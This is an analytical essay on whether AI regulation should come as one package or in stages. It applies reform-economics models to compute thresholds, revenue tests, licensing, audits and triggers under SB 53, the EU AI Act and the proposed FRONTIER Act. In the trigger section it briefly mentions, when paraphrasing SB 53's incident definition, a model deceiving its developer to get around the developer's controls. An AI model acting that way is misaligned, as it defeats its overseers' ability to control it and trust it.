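In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) are more favourable to stages. Their model of reform in Eastern Europe includes both identity uncertainty and aggregate uncertainty. They find that reform in stages may be easier to start than a package, and that each stage should create a constituency for the next.

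Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, explains why those constituencies would push for more reform. The reforms are complementary, meaning that each works poorly without the others. Freeing prices, for instance, achieves little while factory managers have no incentive to respond to them. Voters who like the results of the first reform cannot keep them by stopping there, because a half-reformed economy is unsustainable. They have to continue the reforms or reverse them, and good early results make them willing to continue. Roland therefore advises starting with the reforms most likely to please voters.

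The condition behind this argument is easy to write down. Let *C* be what an interest expects from completing both stages, *S* what it expects from staying with the first stage alone, and *R* the cost of undoing the first stage. If its original position counts as zero, going back is worth −R. It will support the second stage only if

C > S and C > −R.

Where a group has a veto, the condition has to hold for that group, whatever everyone else prefers.

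Grigoriadis's lecture slides, *Transition*, restate the model with *S* always below −*R*, so only the second comparison matters. An interest for which *S* is −3, *R* is 2 and *C* is −1 would reject the complete reform at the outset, because it would lose 1. After the first stage, it would vote to finish, because it would still lose only 1 that way, compared with 2 by going back and 3 by staying.

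Suppose a law so far only requires a large AI developer to publish safety plans. The developer loses 0.2 by publishing, and adding audits would bring its total loss to 2. It would lose 0.5 from repeal, because it would have to dismantle its reporting system and customers might ask why it had stopped publishing. The developer does best under the existing law, so it defends that law and fights the next stage. A comfortable first stage therefore endangers the second, because the groups that must consent to the change would rather keep the law as it is.

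Roland notes an inconsistency in the usual case against partial reform. If reforms are strongly complementary, a partial reform cannot stall, because nobody will put up with it for long. Anyone who fears stalling must therefore think the first stage is tolerable by itself. Disclosure rules for AI developers are mostly tolerable. A first stage that required developers to use accredited assessors when hardly any existed would be much less tolerable, and developers might then welcome a second stage that set up proper accreditation, even if it added some stricter duties. But a first stage that is hard to live with also gives everyone a reason to reverse it, and a legislature that designs one takes that risk.

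### What stages are worth when nobody knows whether a law will work

The other advantage of stages is that a government can abandon a mistake cheaply. Suppose a law has an even chance of turning out well or badly. As a package it is worth 10 if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, the legislature repeals it, at a total loss of 6. The package is then worth, on average,

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

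In stages, the first part costs 1 while it runs alone, but it reveals whether the whole law will work. If it will, the legislature completes it, having lost another 1 through delay, for a final value of 8. If not, the legislature undoes the first stage at a cost of 1, for a total loss of 2. Stages are worth

0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.

The stages are worth more than the package here because failure loses 2 instead of 6. If undoing the whole package would lose 12, the package would be worth −1 and nobody would vote for it. The staged version would still be worth 3, which makes it easier to start.

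With the original numbers, the package is better than stages once the chance of success exceeds two-thirds. At 80 per cent, the package is worth 6.8 and stages are worth 6.0, because with stages the legislature would be accepting a delay to guard against an unlikely failure. If the first stage provides no information about the second, the delay has no benefit and only makes stages worth less.

Grigoriadis's slides also show that a package is always at least as good as stages if people know how the reform will turn out overall and are unsure only about their own fate. The economic case for stages therefore depends on uncertainty about the overall outcome. AI regulation has plenty of it, since nobody knows how much harm a given duty would prevent. But the case holds only if the first stage reduces that uncertainty. Two years of published safety plans may show whether developers write good plans,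 but they will provide little evidence about whether auditors can find the faults that the plans leave out.

Dewatripont and Roland add that firms may invest more when change comes in stages. A firm facing one huge and uncertain change has good reason to delay investing until it sees what survives, and a smaller change gives it less reason to wait. As in Ciccone's version of the trade model, such investment can also create defenders.

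### Splitting the opposition

*Gradualism versus Big Bang* (Wei 1997) finds that well-designed stages can also get a beneficial reform past a majority that might block it as a package, because stages can divide the reform's opponents.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 interests lose 3 each from extending an AI law to hospitals, and a different 30 lose 3 each from extending it to banks. Each extension benefits the other 70 interests by 2 each. In a single vote on both, 60 interests lose 1 each overall and 40 gain 4 each, so the package fails 40 to 60 despite a total gain of 100. In separate votes, each extension passes 70 to 30.

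The hospitals and banks could try to prevent this by agreeing to vote down both extensions. But this agreement is also time-inconsistent. If the banks first help defeat the hospital measure, the hospitals then gain 2 by voting for the bank measure. The banks can foresee this, so they have little reason to join. A trade association that both belong to might be able to hold them to the deal.

This method can also get bad laws passed. If each extension gave the others only 1, both would still pass 70 to 30, although each would do more harm than good. The method doesn't work against a group with a veto, which can stop a measure without allies. It suits widening steps because they can reach one sector at a time. A tightening step usually falls on the same developers as the previous stage, so there is nobody to split off.

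Wei's second result is that when people would prefer either a package or staged reform to no reform, the package is often better in both political support and economic efficiency. A government that already has the votes for the whole programme gains nothing by dividing its opponents, and staging the reform gives them another chance to win.

| What to check | Favours a package | Favours stages |
|---|---|---|
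| Evidence from the first stage | Would reveal little about the later duties | Would show whether the later duties are worth having |
| Cost of undoing the whole law | Low | High |
| Groups with a veto, after the first stage | Could live with it indefinitely | Would rather finish than stay or go back |
| Who loses from each measure | Groups that gain from another measure by more than they lose | Different groups, none with a veto |
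| Support at the outset | Enough for the whole law | Enough only for the first part |

For frontier AI, these checks conflict. Uncertainty about which duties work is a strong reason to regulate in stages. But those who are comfortable with a disclosure-only law may block stricter duties later, which is a strong reason to settle those duties at the same time as disclosure. A legislature can partly avoid this problem by adopting all the duties in one vote and starting them on different dates, although a later legislature may revisit the agreement.

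The choice between a package and stages is also less clear-cut in practice than in the models. Poland's reform of 1990 is the standard example of a package, yet Grigoriadis records that tax and banking reform came only in 1993 and that mass privatisation was delayed by years. Roland observes in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that both camps wanted reforms that nobody could reverse. Supporters of a package relied on speed to stop the next government from undoing the reforms, while supporters of stages relied on the order of the reforms. Roland points out in his 2001 survey that a drawback of speed is that the country is stuck with the package if it is a mistake.

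### Early winners in post-communist countries

Dewatripont and Roland expect people who gain from the first stage of reform to support the second. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found that many people who gained from the first stage in the former communist countries opposed the second.

Most economists at the time worried that reform would bring unemployment and higher prices before it brought growth, and that the voters who lost out would punish the governments responsible. Voters did remove reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, among them Poland, Hungary and Lithuania, but the reforms survived. The World Bank scored each country from 0 to 1 on how far it had freed its internal prices, its external prices and the entry of private firms. Hellman found that, up to the end of 1994, scores in those six countries fell from one year to the next only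 twice, each time from 0.9 to 0.8.

The obstacles came from people who had already gained from the early reforms. Managers who had become owners of their firms stripped the firms' assets. Commercial bankers were making large profits from distorted financial markets and opposed the policies that would have lowered inflation. Local officials kept new firms out of their regions to protect their share of monopoly profits. These groups wanted reform to stop where it was, though none of them had opposed its start or wanted to return to central planning.

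Everyone else lost a great deal. By 1994, output averaged 83 per cent of its 1989 level in the most advanced reformers, 72 per cent in the countries that had reformed least, and 65 and 57 per cent in the two groups in between. Countries that changed governments more often also reformed more. The two leading groups averaged just over three and a half changes of chief executive by the end of 1995, while the two slower groups averaged no more than one. Hellman concludes that reformers should worry less about shielding governments from the losers and more about restraining the winners.

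Hellman says that the figures on government turnover cannot establish a causal link, and most of the slow reformers had kept the same president throughout. Some of those presidents may not have wanted reform, even without pressure from bankers. In the notes to *Winners Take All*, Hellman also urges considerable caution with the paper's measure of partial reform, and concedes that countries which began radically were also vulnerable, since early winners can obstruct the many later decisions that even a radical programme involves.

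In *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, Slantchev (2005) tested the two explanations on 25 post-communist countries, judging reform by inflation and by the change in output per person since 1987. High unemployment did not endanger reform, and democracies did at least as well as non-democracies, which counts against the view that losers block reform. The other half of Hellman's argument is harder to check because early winners work through informal pressure and personal contacts, and Slantchev considered their influence extremely difficult, if not impossible, to measure systematically. He could test the prediction that short-lived governments reform more, which should be true if secure governments are those the winners have captured, but he found that a government's stability made no difference among democracies. The evidence that losers are not the main obstacle is therefore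 stronger than the evidence that early winners are, which comes largely from accounts of particular countries.

Roland and Hellman disagree about early winners because they are considering different kinds of gains. An exporter who has benefited from free trade may need a working banking system to grow, and so wants the next reform. A banker who profits from high inflation loses that profit when the next reform ends the inflation. For any early winner, it is therefore useful to find out whether its gain depends on the next stage happening or being blocked.

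The same test works for an AI law. A firm that has trained auditors in expectation of mandatory audits needs the next stage. A consultancy that developers pay to review their safety plans may do well only as long as the law lets developers choose a friendly reviewer. A large developer may value a light disclosure law because it can point to that law when someone proposes a stricter one. In that case, its public support for the first stage is no guide to how it will treat the second.

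### Policymakers against a growing industry

Hellman's early winners owed their strength to the first stage of reform, but AI companies would gain strength without any law as more people use their products. This is why Callander sees policymakers as racing against them. The industry's influence comes partly from the number of votes it can deliver, including those of people who work for its suppliers and customers. A hospital that depends on an AI system may eventually lobby alongside the company that sells it.

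Callander adds that the first companies to succeed can use their political power against rivals by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology, which gives later entrants a reason to copy the established approach. In a staged law, technical standards written during the first stage could become a barrier to rivals, and the companies that benefit would have one more reason to resist changes in the second stage.

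One of Callander's two remedies is to keep market power from turning into political power. The legislature could hand AI regulation to an independent agency. The agency would be harder to overrule because changing its mandate would take a new law, and a filibuster could block that law in the US Senate. The industry might capture the agency, so Callander prefers a new one devoted to AI and set up early. He asks how finance would look today if the United States had created its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. A more modest version would give one existing agency clear responsibility for AI, so that companies could not choose the friendliest regulator.

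The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no part of it has everything it needs to win politically. Rules could separate the businesses with the most money from those with many employees and a story the public likes. The choice between regulating models and regulating the applications built on them would also affect how the industry divides. Callander hopes that competing firms would lobby against each other and so reveal what they know about the technology. But he and Li found in earlier work, which he cites, that policymakers find it harder to get firms' private information about harms when the market is more competitive. Whether rivalry in lobbying would overcome that problem is an open question.

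Without a formal model, Callander can show that policymakers' knowledge and the industry's power grow together, but not whether policymakers will learn which rule they need before the industry can block it. Suppose policymakers will know which rule they need once 400 hospitals use a system, and the industry will be able to block that rule once 600 do. Policymakers win at any speed of adoption, because slower adoption delays their learning as much as it delays the industry's rise. If the figures were reversed, they would lose at any speed.

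The speed of adoption matters because legislation takes time. If a bill needs a year and adoption grows by 100 hospitals a year, the vote happens when 500 hospitals have adopted, and the rule passes. If adoption grows by 300 a year, the vote happens at 700, which is too late for the rule to pass. A later stage that is already in the statute avoids most of this delay, and a first stage that makes companies report incidents could reduce the number of hospitals that policymakers need to observe. Callander's remedies instead raise the level of adoption at which the industry can block a rule.

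Nobody has measured either number for AI. Callander's argument is a good reason to settle difficult questions early and to build an agency before there is a fight over its powers. But a legislature cannot use the argument to work out how many years it has. Callander also treats the industry mostly as a single interest, although AI companies have already taken different sides on particular bills.

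### A procedure for checking a staged law

Someone drafting a staged law can combine these arguments into a short check, to be done before the first stage passes.

1. List the groups that the next stage would affect and the institutions whose work it needs.
2. Write down what each will hold after stage one, including any advantage that lasts only while stage two stays away.
3. Work out what stage two would take from each or give to it, and compare completing with staying put and with going back.
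4. Mark every group or institution that can stop the stage alone, including any that could do so simply by being late.

The last point matters because an actor can block a stage without opposing it. European standards bodies helped delay the AI Act by missing their deadlines, and they did not need to campaign against it to do so.

This example uses a law whose first stage requires large developers to publish safety plans and whose second stage adds yearly audits. The values below are invented, and a real assessment could use rough rankings instead.

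| Group | Going back | Staying | Completing | Veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2 | Yes |
| Audit firms | 0 | 0 | +2 | No |
| Business users | 0 | +0.1 | +1 | No |

Completing the law is worth 1 in total, more than either alternative, and two of the three groups want it. It will still fail, because developers have a veto and prefer to stay where they are by a margin of 1.8. They would accept the audits if the second stage also included a national rulebook worth 3 to them, as in the earlier example, because completing the law would then leave them at +1. Business users would lose 1 from the rulebook and end at zero, slightly worse than staying, but they have no veto. The legislature can make this offer only if it did not already give developers the rulebook in stage one.

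## Choosing what separates the stages: compute thresholds, company size, licences or duties

The groups in a table like this one depend on how the legislature separates the first stage from the next, because each kind of dividing line changes who bears the costs first and who has to wait.

| Dividing line | Who pays first | Who comes next | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers of the largest models | Developers a year or two behind them | Widening, often without a vote |
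| Company size | The richest developers | Smaller and newer developers | Widening |
| Licence | Developers that need permission now | New entrants, and current holders at renewal | Widening, then tightening |
| Duties on developers | Developers that must disclose | The same developers, now facing audits | Tightening |
| Place in the supply chain | Firms that adapt AI for a particular use | The developers that supply them | Widening |

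### Why a fixed compute threshold widens by itself

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue against the classification, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre. California's SB 53 and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

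Developers use more computation every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more of them over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate this growth at four to five times a year. At that pace, a developer whose largest model is at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 18 months, without a new vote by legislators.

Kumar and Manning have forecast how far this could go. Each range in brackets has, by their estimate, a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

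| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning start from the total computing power in use for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divide that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fall within their ranges, but this is a weak test because they used data from those years to fit their projections.

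*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, starts instead from investment in the largest training run. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and count only notable models, so they probably undercount.

These are counts of models, but opposition comes from developers, who are far fewer. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25, trained by only 12 developers. OpenAI and Google accounted for 14 of the models.

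Automatic widening leaves it to opponents to get the threshold raised. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Erben and colleagues also recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that the lower threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and that the regulator should concentrate on the number of models it could examine properly. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

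The FRONTIER Act would make the threshold easier to raise than to lower. A commerce department official would review it at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these are usually a reason to lower it.

A legislature can keep a compute threshold from automatically covering more models over time by tying it to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. Smaller developers would have less to fear from such a rule. But a new model could escape duties that applied to an equally capable model a year earlier, only because a rival had since trained a larger model.

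### Capable models that stay below the line

A compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 per cent a year. Suppose this means a developer needs a quarter as much computation each year for the same result. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold.

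Developers can also improve a model after its original training run by training it further to reason through problems or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws built around the size of the original run may lose their effectiveness as developers rely more on these methods. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the problem by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Erben and colleagues add that any definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to choose designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

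Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on its purpose. If the legislature wants to watch the 10 or 20 most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, it should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and accept that the law will apply to many more developers.

Models that the threshold misses also affect the politics of the next stage. In October 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If models like this stay below the threshold, developers above it can complain that rivals are selling similar capabilities without the same duties, and could use this to argue for widening the law or repealing it.

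### Who enters when a threshold falls tenfold

Suppose Congress enacts a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and later considers lowering it to 10^25. Under Kumar and Manning's central forecasts, this would raise the number of covered models from 24 to 77 at the end of 2026, or from 81 to 165 at the end of 2028. The original threshold would therefore cover 81 models by the end of 2028, about as many as the lower one would cover two years earlier, so a legislature that can wait may not need to vote on lowering it.

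Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives a rough idea of which developers the lower threshold would add. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. If all five are already above 10^26, the lower threshold would add the other seven developers on the mid-2025 list: Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The field has changed since mid-2025, and the law would cover foreign developers only if they did business in the United States.

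The five developers already covered would probably support the change or stay silent, unless they feared that a larger regulator would also ask more of them. Nvidia could easily afford the cost. Mistral and Inflection are much smaller and would have the strongest case to make to legislators. The three Chinese companies might object too, but they have little influence in Congress.

In practice, the fight would be between a few rich companies with little at stake and a few small ones with a lot at stake, though a simple count would put seven developers against five. The small ones might win if they found larger allies, as Europe's developers did when France and Germany took up their case.

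Other developers are just below the new line. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thought were under 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. Their developers know how much computation they used, but may not know how large their next model will be. These developers are the unsure interests in the critical share calculation, and they would watch how the seven fared.

### Why a revenue test keeps small firms quiet

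The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 limits the law's cost relative to a company's size. If a safety plan cost $5 million a year to write and maintain, it would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10 per cent at a company with $50 million.

A revenue test also deprives the largest developers of sympathetic allies. Legislators are more likely to listen to a start-up that says a law will ruin it than to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors take advantage of this. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter of the bill stresses that it covers a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone.

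Revenue alone is a poor guide to what a developer can build, because a well-funded laboratory may train a very large model before it earns much. The FRONTIER Act therefore combines revenue with spending on AI development, both measured over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

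A company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations can be large under one test but not the other. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years is large only under the federal bill. A company that earns $2 billion a year and has spent $300 million on AI over the same period is large only under SB 53. Switching tests would therefore change who opposes the law, even if the duties stayed the same.

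The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft from the same two lead sponsors, protected small companies more than the bill they introduced in July. The draft applied a revenue threshold even to the basic category of "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no revenue test for that category, so a developer with little revenue and a model above the 10^26 compute threshold must still publish a report when it releases the model.

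The FRONTIER Act's tiers also work as stages that each company enters as it grows. A developer that becomes large would generally have 90 days to publish a safety framework and arrange an audit, and one that becomes very large would also have to pay for continuous outside assessment. Congress would not have to vote again for either set of duties to apply. A growing company could anticipate the next tier, but it would have to get an existing law changed to avoid it.

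Lowering a revenue threshold is harder. The companies just below it stayed out of the fight over the first stage because sponsors had promised to spare them. If the legislature then cuts the threshold from $500 million to $50 million, those companies will have reason to oppose the broken promise, and they are likely to outnumber the large developers. A size test is therefore better suited to a law that will later impose stricter duties on the same companies than to one that will later cover more companies, provided the large developers cannot block the stricter duties on their own.

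Another reason to focus on companies, according to Ball, is that developers update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to decide when a changed model needs a new assessment. A rule for the company can cover all its models and its internal practices. Ball's main objection to a fixed model threshold is that it eventually reaches small firms unable to comply, and a company rule also avoids this problem.

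### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

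The two senators' 2025 bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a testing programme in the Department of Energy before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, and fines would start at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

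The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill in 2026, would license only the organisations that assess developers. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism", as Khan explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

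### Why licence holders defend the regime but resist stricter terms

A licence can protect its holders from competition. Suppose four licensed developers share a market worth 100 a year equally, and each spends 3 on meeting the licence terms, which leaves each with 22. If the legislature abolished licensing, two more developers would enter and each of the six would get about 16.7, so the four licence holders would defend the regime.

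Now the regulator wants to add duties that cost each licence holder 4. Each would keep 18, which is better than having no licensing but worse than the 22 they have now, so they will fight the change.

Licence holders will probably welcome a rule that requires more of their rivals to get a licence, but they will resist a decision to grant more licences, which lets new competitors in. Both changes widen the regime, so a legislature that expects incumbents to support widening needs to ask which kind it is planning.

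Supporters of licensing can reply that licences need not be permanent. If each licence lasts two years and renewal depends on meeting the latest terms, a holder that refuses the new duties keeps nothing, rather than the 22 it would keep under a permanent licence, so it would rather accept them and keep 18. Current holders can still lobby against the new terms before they take effect, but they can no longer keep the old terms just by refusing the new ones.

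Developers have to believe that the regulator might refuse to renew their licences. Refusing all four would cut off every hospital and business that uses their models, so the developers might safely resist together. A threat to refuse one is more believable, because the other three can serve its customers. Renewable licences therefore work better in a market with several suppliers, and the regulator should stagger the renewal dates.

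Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would end unless the regulator acted, whereas under a renewable licence it is the developer's permission that ends. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

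The FRONTIER Act would make the government revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if the models it had approved failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough. The bill would excuse a verifier that had spotted the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. Assessments could therefore become stricter without a new act of Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation favours the bill partly for this flexibility, noting that it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Developers pay the verifiers, which is the scheme's weak point, so the bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on verifiers' independence.

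Ball proposes a voluntary alternative. Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A developer that left the scheme would lose this protection, so the certifier could raise its standards without driving developers out, but only until complying costs them more than the protection is worth.

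### Disclosure first, or audits from the start

A developer that has to publish its safety plan mainly has to spend staff time and give up some secrecy. An audit also requires it to show its records to outsiders, who may find that it has not followed the plan. Both duties apply to the same companies, so adding audits later is a tightening step.

Under the FRONTIER Act, audits would start alongside disclosure. Large frontier developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor, and would then be audited annually. The auditor would check only whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer could pass by promising little, so the bill also requires a federal official to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions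 are good enough.

Starting with audits has two political advantages. Auditors earn money from the first year, so they have a reason to defend the law. The official can also make the next tightening by raising the minimum requirements through regulation, without needing a majority in Congress to add a new duty.

The disadvantage is that the first vote becomes harder to win. A developer that would have tolerated disclosure alone may veto disclosure with audits, as the opposition to California's audits suggests. There may also be too few competent auditors at the start, especially because the bill bars any auditor with a financial interest in the developer. A poor first round of audits would give opponents an argument against the whole law.

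One compromise is to begin by auditing a single duty, such as incident reporting. This would cost less than a full audit and still show what auditors can find.

### When weak rules on downstream firms make AI less safe

A legislature can also begin by regulating the firms that adapt general-purpose AI for medicine, banking or another field. These firms are closer to the people at risk, and rules for them do not apply to the largest developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how regulating only these firms can reduce safety.

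In the simplest version of the model, a general developer first brings a system to some level of safety, and a specialist then raises that level. Each firm pays for its own contribution, and the cost rises with the square of that contribution, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue.

Suppose that a final safety level of *b* brings in revenue of 2*b*, which the firms split equally, and that a contribution of *x* costs *x*². Without rules, each firm contributes 0.5, because contributing more would add more to its costs than to its revenue. The final level is 1, and each firm makes a profit of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.

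Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.8. The general developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 even if it receives a system with no safety work, so the general developer does none and earns 0.8, slightly more than before. The specialist does all the safety work and keeps only 0.16. The final level of safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

| Minimum for general developer | Minimum for specialist's product | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
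|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The numbers are invented, but the last row illustrates the paper's other main result. When the rule binds both firms, each can count on the other to do its part, and both earn more than they would with no rule. When the same strict standard applies only to the specialist, the general developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes nearly all the profit.

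These profits also affect whether the next stage will pass. If stage one is the weak rule for specialists, extending the law to both firms would raise the general developer's profit from 0.80 to 0.84, so it has a reason to agree. If stage one is the strict rule for specialists, the same extension would cut the general developer's profit from 1.19 to 0.84, and it will resist. The specialist gains from the extension in both cases.

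The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, that penalties are strict enough to make every firm either comply or leave the market, and that the specialist can build on the general developer's safety work but never undoes it. Backfiring also requires that the general developer would have invested something in safety without the rule. If customers did not care about safety, there would be no such investment for a weak rule to displace. The even split is also a simplification. In the full model, the firms bargain over revenue after they learn the rule.

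In a simulation in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general developer and three specialists, each in a different field, can invest in performance as well as safety. Regulating only the specialists lowered total safety and safety in two of the three fields, while regulating only the general developer raised safety slightly in all three. The EU's stages follow the safer of these two approaches, since its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, well before most of its duties for high-risk uses.

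## Choosing how firmly the later stage is fixed in advance

The legislature must also decide how much of the next stage to settle in the first act, whatever separates the stages. It can note that more legislation may follow, or it can enact the later duty in that act with a starting date. The table ranks five devices by how much opponents have to do to stop the later stage, from least to most.

| Device | If nobody acts | Who can change that | Common way to fail |
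|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of future legislation | No later stage | The legislature, with a new act | Nobody introduces a bill, or it dies in committee |
| Mandatory review | A report but no new duty | The legislature, with a new act | Legislators ignore the report |
| Power delegated to a regulator | The old rule stays | The regulator, within limits set by the legislature | The regulator hesitates, or loosens the rule |
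| Automatic trigger | The duty starts when a model or an incident meets the condition | The legislature, or whoever defines and measures the condition | Developers avoid meeting the condition, or don't report that they have |
| Duty enacted with a future date | The duty starts on that date | The legislature, a higher government or a court | Postponement shortly before the date |

### Promises and reviews

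The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, contains only the weakest kind of promise about a later stage. One of its findings is that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but this does not commit anyone to act. Smaller companies that want to stay outside the law have nothing to defeat until a legislator writes a bill.

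SB 53 includes a mandatory review, an annual report on the law's scope. The California Department of Technology writes it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A recommendation gives supporters of a wider scope an official document to base a bill on, but the legislature can receive one every year and never vote on it. A stronger version would require a floor vote on each recommendation, so that members at least had to take a public position.

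### Powers that regulators may not use

SB 53 nearly gave California's attorney general a limited power to adjust its scope. If the attorney general had not used it, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general could not have extended the law to less well-resourced developers or to those well behind the frontier. The largest expansion of scope would therefore still have needed a new act of the legislature.

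The European Commission has a similar power over the EU's compute threshold. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, it "shall adopt delegated acts" (rules made under authority given to it by an existing law) to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, so "shall" is less binding than it sounds. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission was still hesitating in April. Bertuzzi sees a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies.

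Who gains from a regulator's hesitation depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. In Europe, the compute threshold is fixed, so the law covers more models as training compute grows, and hesitation hurts developers who want relief. If the Commission had to act before the law could cover more models, hesitation would help those developers.

A regulator can also use a delegated power to shrink a later stage. The European Union has amended the AI Act so that the Commission can limit some high-risk duties for regulated products where other EU safety law protects people at least as well. It must adopt the delegated acts by August 2027, a year before the duties for those products begin. Legislators who delegate therefore have to think about who will hold the power later, which is one reason Callander wants an independent agency.

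### If-then triggers

An if-then rule imposes a duty once a model can do a specified thing or a specified event happens. The EU's AI Act has one for general-purpose models. A model counts as a systemic risk if suitable tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does.

In July 2025 the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed a version in which developers would write the conditions themselves. They would include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document what they did about it. The enacted SB 53 keeps much of this approach. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the precautions they take in response. A developer might write that if a model can guide a novice through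 making a pathogen, the developer will have a block on such requests in place before releasing the model.

No legislator has to vote when that capability appears. But the developer chooses both the threshold and the response, so it can set a high threshold and a mild response. It can also revise them if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A regulator could instead set the thresholds and have independent testers measure whether models reach them. Opponents would then probably shift to arguing that the test exaggerates the danger.

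A legislature could also use an incident as the trigger. SB 53 defines "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and a later law could make audits mandatory after one occurs. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. If nobody is hurt, a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face would count only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and had done so in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Audits would therefore start late. Developers would also have a reason not to report incidents, since reporting one would bring stricter duties.

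### Illinois: audits with a starting date

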